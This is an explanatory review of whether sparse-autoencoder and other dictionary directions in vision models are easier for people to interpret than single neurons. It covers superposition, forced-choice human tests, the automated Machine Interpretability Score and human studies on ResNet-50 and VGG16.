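# How much more interpretable sparse dictionary directions are than neurons in vision models

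## Neurons, directions and the test of human understanding, 2020 to 2023

Vision models are neural networks that compute something from an image, often a label such as "tabby cat". Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, transforms it, and passes the new list, called its activations, to the next layer. Training sets the weights that determine these numbers, so no engineer decides what each number represents. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out after training, usually by splitting the network into small units in the hope that a person can recognize what each unit responds to.

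Researchers can study a network's built-in units, its neurons, or they can use a separate procedure to find directions, which are combinations of many neurons. There are theoretical reasons to expect directions to be easier to understand, but researchers can only find out how much easier by running experiments, and the first experiments tested neurons.

### What the units are

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. All these numbers come from the same filter, so researchers commonly average them over the image and treat the result as one neuron.

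A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and carries a list of numbers for each patch, known as the residual stream, from layer to layer. Some layers mix information between patches, while the feedforward layers process each patch separately. The units inside the feedforward layers are the transformer's neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could scramble the coordinates of a representation like the residual stream with a linear transformation and undo it in the weights that follow without changing the model, so no single coordinate is special. In convolutional and feedforward layers, an activation function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately. This gives some reason to expect the network's features (the visual patterns it represents) to line up with neurons, but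 does not guarantee that they will.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. A direction's activation on an image is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Images can be ranked by that sum, just as they can by a single neuron's activation. A neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron.

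Olah and colleagues, who say they spent thousands of hours studying neurons, thought most of them were understandable. Their examples include neurons for curves at a particular angle and for dog heads in any pose. But they also describe a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional network from Google, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The three have no subtle property in common. Synthetic images optimized to excite the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they make a network much harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them represents 25 pairs of meanings.

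### Why neurons would be polysemantic

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has neurons, along overlapping directions. A layer with two neurons and three features is enough to show the idea. Suppose that each pattern, when it is present, produces these activations:

| Pattern in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 |
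| Car front | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Brick wall | −1 | 0 |

The three patterns can be drawn as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Neuron 1 responds equally to cat faces and car fronts, so the images that activate it most would be a mixture of the two. The direction with weights (0.5, 0.87) has an activation of 1 for a cat face and −0.5 for either of the other patterns, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero. The next layer can therefore receive a signal for cat faces alone, although neither neuron provides one.

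This works as long as the patterns rarely occur together. An image with both a cat face and a car front gives activations of (1, 0), so each pattern reads at only half strength. If all three patterns are present, they cancel to (0, 0), the same as in an image with none of them. Superposition thus depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most images, and on the network tolerating some interference when features do occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

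Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

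Their analysis of the same network without its final ReLU explains what holds superposition back. The loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second grows whenever two directions overlap, and in the linear case it always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. Adding the ReLU changes this, because negative overlaps cost nothing when only one feature is present, as in the example above. Real layers also have far more room than two dimensions offer. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

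All this evidence comes from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Superposition is also not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites a mathematical result that random initialization can leave neurons polysemantic even when a network has more neurons than features. So a neuron that responds to both cats and cars does not prove that the layer has too few neurons for its features.

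### How dictionary learning finds directions

A layer has infinitely many directions, and under superposition nobody knows in advance which ones the network uses. Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each activation is approximately a combination of a few of them. This search can succeed because the combinations are sparse. In general, one cannot recover a long list of numbers from a shorter list computed from it, but work on compressed sensing has shown that one often can if most of the numbers in the long list are zero.

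The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained for this purpose on the activations of the larger one, whose own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns a layer's activations a into a usually much longer list z, with one entry for each dictionary element:

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

â = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one dictionary element, a direction in the space of the layer's neurons, and the matching entry of z is how active that element is. In the standard form, training minimizes

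‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. A higher λ gives fewer active elements and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more elements than neurons can usually rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. In the two-neuron example, a dictionary made up of the neurons themselves would represent a cat face as 0.5 of one and 0.87 of the other, for a penalty of 1.37λ. A dictionary that contains the cat-face direction needs only one element at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. The decoder's columns must have a fixed length, or the SAE could reduce the penalty by making z smaller and the columns longer. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) kept 38 of 7,680 entries for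 most of the vision transformers it studied.

Two older methods also find directions. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, so it represents each activation by adding directions without subtracting any. K-means sorts the activations into K clusters and uses the center of each cluster as a direction, so it represents each activation with a single direction.

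These objectives reward compact descriptions of activations. None of them measures whether people can understand those descriptions, so that needs a separate test.

### The forced-choice task

Most of the later work builds on a test from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). The paper tested whether synthetic images made to excite a neuron help people understand it, using ordinary photographs as the baseline.

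1. The researchers pass a large collection of images through the network and rank them by the neuron's activation. Borowski's team used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs.
2. They take nine images from the top of the ranking and nine from the bottom. A participant sees the strongly activating nine on one side of the screen and the weakly activating nine on the other.
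3. Two new images, the queries, appear in the middle. One comes from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom.
4. The participant picks the query that they think also activates the neuron strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The screen then shows the right answer.
5. The share of correct answers, averaged over people, is the score. Guessing gives 50%.

Lay participants needed no knowledge of neural networks. They were told only that a computer program had "favorite" images and that they should find another one.

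In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 neurons of InceptionV1. They were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance with no reference images. A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 neurons, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Neurons that looked especially interpretable did not score significantly higher than randomly chosen ones. The number of examples mattered more, and accuracy fell to 73% when people saw one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones. After this, photographs became the usual way to show people what a unit does.

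A high score means that a unit's strongest images share a pattern that people can recognize in a new image. This is related to having a single meaning, but a unit with two meanings can also score well. If a neuron's nine reference images are five cat faces and four car fronts, a participant who notices both groups can still place a new car front correctly. Borowski and colleagues found that difficult neurons tended to have diverse reference images. They also found that participants often answered correctly for reasons the researchers could not identify.

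The task covers only the two ends of the ranking, a deliberate choice meant to estimate the best performance people could reach. Most images a network processes fall in between. The task also reveals little about what makes a neuron respond, because a person may match birds with birds when the neuron responds to feathers, or to the sky behind them. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes a separate task for this, in which people see two versions of an image with different regions covered and judge which change affects the neuron less. Neither task measures what the neuron contributes to the network's final answer, and later work also found flaws in the forced-choice format itself.

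### The neuron baseline of 2023

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the task from one network to nine. They had two reasons to think scale might improve interpretability. A larger network has more neurons, so there is less need to put features in superposition. Earlier research had also found that models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same visual patterns.

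To study model size, they compared networks from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. In between were wider and deeper convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B. To study dataset size, they compared versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on 1 million ImageNet images with versions trained on 400 million LAION images. The ninth model was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input.

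Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 neurons from each model by picking a layer at random and then a neuron within it. In the transformers, they used only the feedforward layers. Each neuron had ten different sets of images, and three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered each set, for a total of 30 people per neuron. Including additional experiments, the study covered 767 neurons and over 1,900 participants. It collected 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for attention and care. The responses were published as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which later made it possible to calibrate automated versions of the task.

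With photographs as the reference images, all nine models scored about 80%. Colin and colleagues report 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, the version of ViT-B with patches 32 pixels wide. Zimmermann and colleagues had set 10 percentage points as the smallest practically relevant difference and found no difference that large between any two models. Most of the differences were not statistically significant either. ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs, scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest. The models' ImageNet classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no visible relation to how well people understood their neurons. Training on the 400 million images did not raise the overall scores, although in both models trained on them the later layers were easier to understand than the early ones.

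This is good evidence that scale brought no large benefit within the range tested, but the comparisons do not isolate scale. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt differ in design as well as size. The versions trained on LAION also learned by a different method, matching images to captions, so a gain from more data could in principle have hidden a loss from the method. A model with 89 million parameters is also small compared with the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer that already existed, though that model's weights were not public. The authors thought it unlikely that larger models would change the picture.

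Absolute scores also depend on who takes the test and how, so comparisons are safest within a single study. Borowski's participants, for example, reached 92% on GoogLeNet in a laboratory. The choice of queries matters even more. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the models with queries from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very strongest, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. Participants could recognize the images that activated a neuron most strongly, but they understood its responses to other images much less well.

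The study tested only neurons. It explicitly assumes that features line up with single neurons, and defends this by noting that people did much better than chance, but concedes that this does not rule out other ways of encoding features. Under superposition, a poor score may reflect the choice of unit more than the network, and a larger model could have clearer directions while its neurons stay just as hard to read. The result therefore provides a baseline for directions but does not show how their interpretability changes with scale. The neurons of ResNet-50 already score 83% on this version of the task, so directions could improve on them by at most 17 points.

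## Automated scores and the first comparison, 2023 and 2024

Having people test every unit would be far too expensive. The 2023 human study cost at least $12,000 and covered 767 neurons, while the networks in a 2024 survey had about 84,000 units each on average. Directions add to the expense because each run of dictionary learning produces a new set to test.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to predict people's scores from the neurons' activations alone. They expected neurons to be easier to understand if they responded at one clear spot in an image or were rarely active, but found no meaningful relation in either case. Software that estimates how similar two images look to people was a more promising option. If the software rates the images that activate a unit most strongly as similar, a person should be able to see what they have in common.

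### An index for neurons and directions

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used this idea to compare neurons with directions from the same layer. They defined an interpretability index for any unit u, based on its five maximally activating images x₁ to x₅:

II(u) = (1/5) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here sim measures the similarity between two images. The paper calls the index an average over pairs, but the printed formula divides by 5 instead of the number of pairs. This scales every score by the same factor, so the ranking of units does not change.

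They tried three similarity measures. The simplest compares the average colors of the two images. LPIPS, a perceptual measure, runs both images through an image classifier and compares its internal activations. The third checks only whether the images have the same label, such as "truck".

They also simulated the forced-choice task. The software receives a unit's nine strongest images and two queries, finds the reference image most similar to each query, and picks the query with the closer match. Unlike the people in the original task, it does not use the weakly activating images. Its accuracy was often close to 100%, which made units hard to distinguish, so the main comparison used the index.

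People had judged only neurons in this study, so the scores for directions came entirely from software. The case for trusting those scores rests on how well the software matched people's choices for neurons, and the match was modest. Klindt and colleagues measured it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. With LPIPS, the AUC reached at most 0.71, in early layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and was lower in later layers.

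For this reason, they limited the rest of the analysis to one early layer, layer 1, which has 256 neurons. They also switched to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. The check against people and the comparison of units therefore used different networks and images.

### K-means, sparse autoencoders and neurons

K-means gave the best directions, with a mean index of −0.0159. The best SAE across the sizes and sparsity penalties that Klindt and colleagues tried reached −0.0188. Both methods beat the neurons, whose scores the paper shows in box plots without giving a mean in the text. Changing the number of clusters between 128 and 512 made no difference, so the advantage did not come from having more directions than neurons. K-means also improved on the neurons when it was given only the more interpretable half of them, or only the less interpretable half.

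These scores do not translate into a percentage gain in understanding. They are negative, presumably because LPIPS measures how different two images are, so zero would mean five identical images. The K-means score is 15% closer to zero than the SAE score, but that percentage depends on LPIPS, and another similarity measure would give a different one. The index also has no chance level, and nobody has measured how many more correct answers people give when it rises by 0.003. It can rank sets of units, but it does not show whether the differences are large enough for a person to notice.

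K-means may also have scored higher than the SAE partly because of how clustering works. A cluster groups images that produce similar activations across the whole layer, so the images closest to its center are likely to resemble each other. In supplementary analyses, Klindt and colleagues ranked images by distance from the center, which is stricter than ranking them by a weighted sum. An SAE learns parts that can be added together to describe an image, and two images that share one part may differ in everything else.

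Combining neurons does not generally make them more interpretable. For every pair of neurons in the layer, the researchers put the two activations on a common scale, added them, and compared the index of the sum with that of the better neuron. Most sums scored worse, although a good fraction scored better. Neurons that were already interpretable benefited least. The index also dropped sharply for directions halfway between two K-means centers, so K-means had found particular directions that score well, surrounded by many that do not.

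Klindt and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the simulated forced-choice task. The usual task covers only the extremes of each unit's range of activations, and they made it harder by drawing images from nearer the middle. Accuracy fell for both neurons and directions, but the K-means directions stayed ahead at every level of difficulty. Their lead was largest when the software matched images by color, smaller with LPIPS, and smallest with labels, so much of the gain in this layer came from directions whose images had similar colors. Grouping by color is plausible in an early layer, but the result is weak evidence about later layers, where a unit might respond to dog heads or wheels.

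### The same gap without training

Klindt and colleagues then repeated the analysis on an untrained network with random weights. The K-means directions beat the neurons there too.

This is a serious problem for the simplest interpretation of the result, that a trained network stores features in superposition and clustering recovers them. Random filters respond differently to a blue sky and a green lawn, so clustering their activations can group images by color even though the network has no features to recover. Some of the gap in a trained network may arise the same way. Attributing the gap to learned features requires knowing how much training widens it, and the paper's text does not include that figure.

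Training did change what the images that activated a unit had in common. Color was the best predictor of which images activated a unit in the untrained network, while labels became more useful after training. This suggests that the trained network's units reflect something it learned, but that applies to neurons as well as directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem in transformers, so a network with random weights is a useful control for any automated score.

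### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice task more closely. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) uses both sets of reference images and estimates the probability of a correct answer. They replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, a newer similarity model whose developers had adjusted it to match people's judgments of which images look alike. The calculation has four steps:

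1. For each query q, average its similarity to the nine strongly activating images, E⁺, and subtract its average similarity to the nine weakly activating ones, E⁻. This gives Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
2. Subtract the result for the weakly activating query from the result for the strongly activating one. The margin is m = Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻).
3. Convert the margin into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The published formula is p = σ(αm), where α controls how quickly the probability rises with the margin.
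4. Average p over 20 tasks with different images for the same unit.

Suppose the strongly activating query has a similarity of 0.55 to the strongly activating references and 0.25 to the others, a difference of 0.30. For the weakly activating query, the similarities are 0.25 and 0.45, a difference of −0.20. The margin is the first difference minus the second, or 0.5. A margin of zero would give the software no basis for choosing, and the probability would be 0.5.

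The constant α is the only part of the score fitted to human answers. Zimmermann and colleagues set it to 0.16 using 5% of the neurons that people had judged. The score in the example is then σ(0.08) = 0.52, barely better than guessing, even though the two queries are easy to tell apart.

The published scores cannot have come from this formula. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so the margin cannot exceed 4. Even a margin of 4 would give only 0.65, but the paper reports averages of 0.99 for the easiest neurons. Dividing the margin by 0.16 instead gives σ(3.125) = 0.96 for the example, and a score of 0.99 then requires a margin of about 0.74. The 0.16 is therefore almost certainly a divisor. The paper's appendix does not correct the formula, and an earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), contains the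 same one. Anyone who implements the MIS from the printed text would get scores close to 0.5.

### How well the score matches people

The test again used the human answers from 2023, which cover nine networks in 14 experimental conditions. Across these conditions, the average MIS and the average human score had a correlation of 0.98. Across individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80. Only about 30 people judged each neuron, so the human scores contain some random error. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated by simulation that this error limits the correlation across neurons to about 0.82, so 0.80 is close to the highest value the MIS could have reached on this data.

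Replacing DreamSim with LPIPS as the similarity model lowered the correlation for individual neurons to about 0.5, although the correlation across networks stayed just as high. The interpretability index of 2023 relies mainly on LPIPS, so it is probably a rough guide to any one unit. An average over 256 units is more reliable, provided that the software makes the same kinds of errors for directions as for neurons.

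A stronger test used the MIS to predict how well people would do on neurons that nobody had tested. From these neurons, the researchers selected the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The highest scores averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 236 people did the forced-choice task. As predicted, they did best on the high-scoring neurons and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen neurons in between. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values, with a correlation of 0.85 for the new neurons.

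This shows that the MIS can separate clear neurons from obscure ones, but these groups were about 40 points apart. A comparison between neurons and directions may depend on differences of a few points, which is a much harder test. People also judged only neurons, so neither experiment checked the score on directions. Later human tests conflicted with the MIS ranking of VGG16 and ResNet-50.

### What 835 networks show about neurons

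Because their method needed no paid participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimated that the same survey with human participants would have cost more than a billion dollars. They left out the first and last layers of each network and units whose activation never changed. In vision transformers, they scored only the linear layers in each attention head, a component that mixes information between patches.

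The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. The best neurons scored about 0.95 in every network, so the differences came mostly from the lowest-scoring neurons. In the networks with the widest spread, the scores formed two groups, one similar to the scores in other networks and one only slightly above 0.5. Colin and colleagues link this tail of uninterpretable neurons to superposition. If they are right, using directions instead of neurons would improve interpretability most in the networks with the longest tails.

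More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable neurons. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average MIS was about −0.5, whereas the human study of nine networks found no visible relation. GoogLeNet, with an accuracy of 69%, scored 0.908, while a CAFormer (a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers) with an accuracy of 88% scored 0.864. One version of ResNet-50 was an exception, scoring 0.901 with an accuracy of 81%.

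Accuracy depends on a network's design, training data and training method as well as its size, and the survey did not vary these separately. The result makes it less likely that scale alone will make neurons easier to understand, but it does not show that size makes them harder to understand.

The survey gives some support to the idea that more neurons reduce the need for superposition. Wider layers had higher scores than narrower layers of the same network. When convolutional and linear layers were sorted into five groups by relative width, the correlation between average width and average score was 0.94. Across individual layers it was only about 0.25, so width explains little about any particular layer. Width also tends to change with depth. Scores started high, dipped in the first fifth of the network, then rose before falling again in the last tenth. Across individual layers, the correlation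 between score and depth was about 0.4 for most layer types.

Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training on ImageNet. Its neurons scored above chance before training began, and judging by the images that activated them most, they seemed to respond largely to color. This agrees with the 2023 result for an untrained network. After one round, the average MIS jumped to about 0.93, mostly because of the later layers. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved.

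The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize. If so, the MIS can fall while the network's representations improve. A unit can score high for responding to something as simple as the color blue.

### Two layers with sparse autoencoders

The survey covered only neurons, so it shows how their scores vary between networks but not whether the gain from directions grows or shrinks with scale. The paper's appendix does apply the MIS to SAEs, in one layer each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.

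In the GoogLeNet layer, the neurons already had an average MIS of 0.912. Zimmermann and colleagues trained standard SAEs and gated SAEs, a variant that can reconstruct activations more faithfully with the same number of active elements. Neither type scored clearly higher than the other, and neither improved much on the neurons.

The neurons in the ResNet-50 layer averaged 0.854, which left more room for improvement. SAEs with ten times as many elements as the layer had neurons scored up to 0.922, a gain of 6.8 points. Stronger sparsity penalties raised the score from 0.892 with 233 active elements to 0.916 with 99, but it then leveled off, staying between 0.915 and 0.922 with 75 or fewer. Even the least sparse SAE scored 3.8 points higher than the neurons, so the gain did not depend on picking the best setting.

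The SAEs scored similarly in both layers, so the gain depended mainly on how well the neurons scored. This is roughly what one would expect if some layers already give most features their own neuron. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that this can happen in an idealized classifier. Each neuron encodes one variable if the classifier has exactly as many neurons as underlying variables, its activations cannot be negative, and its training favors small activations. The paper also proves that when the variables are sparse, a layer can mix them across fewer neurons than variables, and dictionary learning can still recover them as long as different combinations remain distinguishable after mixing.

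Nobody has shown that this explains the difference between the GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 layers. There are only two layers, and they come from networks that differ in design as well as size. The appendix also has no untrained network for comparison. It has no human participants either, so the 6.8 points are a prediction of how much better people would do with the SAE's directions.

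## Human tests of dictionary elements in convolutional networks, 2024 to 2026

The MIS predicted that people would understand an SAE's directions better than neurons in at least one layer of ResNet-50. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of comparison with people. They recruited 481 participants for three online experiments, two on ResNet-50 and one on VGG16, an older convolutional network. The first version of the paper, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), covered only ResNet-50.

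Participants did the same forced-choice task as in the earlier human studies. One group saw only neurons and the other only dictionary elements. Each person did 40 trials, each on a different unit. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than five of nine practice trials right or failed more than one of five attention checks. This left 138 people in the first experiment and 133 in the second.

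### Pairing each neuron with a dictionary element

The researchers tested 80 units of each kind per network. For ResNet-50, they started with 80 neurons from the human study of 2023, spread over 43 layers. They then needed a dictionary element to compare with each one. They used CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability), a dictionary learning method based on non-negative matrix factorization. Because CRAFT cannot handle negative activations, they replaced some of the original neurons with the matching ones in the next layer. The procedure for each neuron was as follows:

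1. Find the 300 images that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Record the activations of the whole layer on these images in a table A, with one row per image and one column per neuron.
3. Approximate A as UWᵀ by minimizing ‖A − UWᵀ‖², the sum of the squared errors, with no negative numbers allowed in U or W. W has ten columns, and each is a dictionary element. Each row of U lists how active the ten elements are in one image.
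4. Note which element is most active in each image, and keep the one that comes first most often.
5. Rank images by the activation of that element, and use the ranking to build the trials.

For example, if 180 of a neuron's 300 images show cat faces and 120 show car fronts, a successful factorization gives each pattern its own element, and step 4 keeps the one for cat faces. Participants in the neuron group then see cats mixed with cars, while those in the dictionary group see only cats.

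Colin and colleagues compared each neuron with only the most common of its ten dictionary elements. They considered choosing an element at random, but it might capture only noise, since a neuron probably has fewer than ten meanings. They also considered choosing the element that matters most to the network's output, but this would favor the dictionary because the neurons were not selected that way. Choosing by frequency avoids both problems, but an element that dominates many images may be easier to recognize than the other nine, so the experiments do not measure how interpretable a typical dictionary element is.

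A direction could also be easy to recognize but irrelevant to what the network does. To check for this, the researchers set a unit's activation to zero, ran the rest of the network, and measured how far the score for the image's label fell. They averaged the drop over the 300 images that activated the unit most strongly. In the 2024 version, removing an element lowered the score significantly more than removing a neuron, except in the first of ResNet-50's four blocks of layers. The 2026 version concludes more cautiously that elements matter at least as much as neurons. That caution seems right, because removing an element can change many neurons at once, and a larger change would tend to lower the score more. The check still makes it unlikely that the elements are easier to recognize because they are irrelevant to the network.

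### The category shortcut

In the first experiment, people were right 78.8% of the time with ResNet-50's neurons and 83.5% with its dictionary elements, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 points. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and between units, the elements' advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

The fair comparison is between the elements and the neurons in the same experiment, which scored 78.8%. Neurons scored 83% in the 2023 study, almost the same as the elements here, but that study recruited different people and used slightly different units. Using the older score would wrongly suggest that dictionary learning brought no benefit.

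The task also has a flaw that could distort both scores. In one trial, the weakly activating images made it obvious that the neuron did not detect monkeys. A participant could rule out the query image that resembled those images and choose the other without knowing what the neuron did respond to. This shortcut is most useful in late layers, where a neuron may respond strongly to a few categories and hardly at all to the rest.

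The second experiment tried to remove it by matching the categories on the two sides. The researchers took the labels of a unit's strongly activating images and looked for ten images with the same mix of labels among the 400 that activated the unit least. If there were not enough, they searched again with broader labels, going up as many as three levels in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. At a broad enough level, two different kinds of animal count as the same category.

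People now scored 76.2% with neurons and 85.1% with dictionary elements (p < 0.001). Most of the change came from neurons in the last block of layers, where accuracy fell sharply, as one would expect if people had been using the shortcut there.

The matching only partly removed the shortcut. A neuron that responds to fish scales will respond to most photographs of fish, so there may be no fish among the 400 images that activate it least. In such cases the researchers matched images by broader categories, such as animals, which still let a person tell a fish from a dog. The statistical analysis has no group for trials matched on exact ImageNet labels, which suggests there were few or none.

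It is also unclear whether matching increased the advantage of dictionary elements. The gain rose from 4.7 points to 8.9, but the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The 8.9-point estimate is less vulnerable to the shortcut, but the gap between the two estimates shows how much results can vary between experiments on the same network.

The third experiment applied the matched version of the task to VGG16. Accuracy was 77.1% with neurons and 81.5% with dictionary elements. The third experiment in the 2024 paper instead added synthetic images to the photographs for ResNet-50. Accuracy was lower for both kinds of unit, at 74.1% with neurons and 80.0% with dictionary elements, a difference of 5.9 points. Dictionary elements consistently scored higher than neurons, by about 4 to 9 points.

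### Turning scores into gains

The matched result for ResNet-50 can support several different answers to the question of how much more interpretable the elements are:

- Accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points.
- Relative to the neurons' score, accuracy rose by 12%, since 85.1/76.2 = 1.12.
- Guessing gives 50%, so people were 26.2 points above chance with neurons and 35.1 points above it with elements. That is 34% more.
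- Errors fell from 23.8% of answers to 14.9%, a reduction of 37%.

An 8.9-point difference in accuracy on a two-choice test may represent a larger difference in understanding, because people who don't recognize the pattern can still guess correctly half the time. In a simple model, a participant recognizes the pattern and answers correctly in a share k of the trials, and guesses in the rest. Accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. This gives 52% for neurons and 70% for elements, a difference of 18 points. The model is too simple, since real participants have partial hunches.

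Which of two gains is larger can also depend on the measure. A five-point increase from 55% to 60% doubles accuracy above chance but removes 11% of the errors. The same increase from 90% to 95% raises accuracy above chance by 12.5% but halves the errors. The choice of measure matters less for the three experiments here, because accuracy for neurons was between 76% and 79% in all of them.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements | Gain in points | Increase above chance | Reduction in errors |
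|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 | 16% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 | 34% | 37% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 | 16% | 19% |

Percentage points are the safest of these measures because they require no assumption about what people would score without understanding the unit. The reduction in errors does not require one either, but it becomes unstable as scores approach 100%. The increase above chance does require one, usually 50%, and a later experiment found that this figure is too low for some networks.

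### Deeper layers gain more

In all three experiments in *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), the advantage of dictionary elements over neurons grew with layer depth. With categories matched, the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) rose by 0.07 with each step in depth for elements. The slope for neurons was 0.09 lower, or about −0.02. People therefore understood elements from deeper layers better than those from early layers, while neurons became no easier to understand. Without matching, both became easier to understand with depth, but elements did so faster.

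One explanation is that early layers represent simple patterns, such as edges and colors, that single neurons can capture reasonably well. Later layers have to distinguish many kinds of objects and may spread them over more neurons. The dictionary elements also had a larger effect on the network's output than neurons did, and this difference grew with depth, which fits the explanation.

The trend across layers suggests that tests confined to early layers, like the comparison with K-means in 2023, could underestimate the gain in later ones. It is not evidence about larger networks, because a late layer of ResNet-50 represents different things from an early one, while a larger network may just have more room to represent the same things.

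### Superposition or size

ResNet-50 gained twice as much as VGG16 in the matched experiments, but this does not show whether larger models gain more, because which network is larger depends on what one counts. ResNet-50 has fewer parameters in total, about 26 million against about 138 million. However, about 124 million of VGG16's parameters are in its last three layers, which are not convolutional. ResNet-50 has more parameters in its convolutional layers, about 23 million against about 15 million, and about three times as many layers overall.

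Colin and colleagues point instead to axis alignment, a measure of how closely dictionary elements line up with single neurons. An element that puts all its weight on one neuron is the same unit as that neuron, so it cannot improve on it. Alignment was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet-50's elements had more room to differ from single neurons in interpretability.

Earlier work had shown that neurons are more interpretable than random directions. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and applied a random rotation to the layer's activations. A rotation replaces the neurons with new directions but loses no information. They scored each unit by how well its activations matched image regions that people had labeled with concepts, and found fewer interpretable units the larger the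 rotation. Well-chosen directions can still be more interpretable than neurons, but how much more depends on how closely the network's features already line up with its neurons.

Low axis alignment is a plausible reason for ResNet-50's larger gain, but it can arise without superposition, as polysemantic neurons can. Colin and colleagues therefore describe ResNet-50's representations as only "potentially more superposed".

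Another human study suggests that directions can be easier to interpret than neurons without coming from a sparse dictionary. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Principal components are at right angles and never outnumber the neurons, so they cannot recover a larger set of overlapping features. For each neuron or component, the researchers showed 22 people two series of images, one in order of activation and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently from left to right. On average, people did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer.

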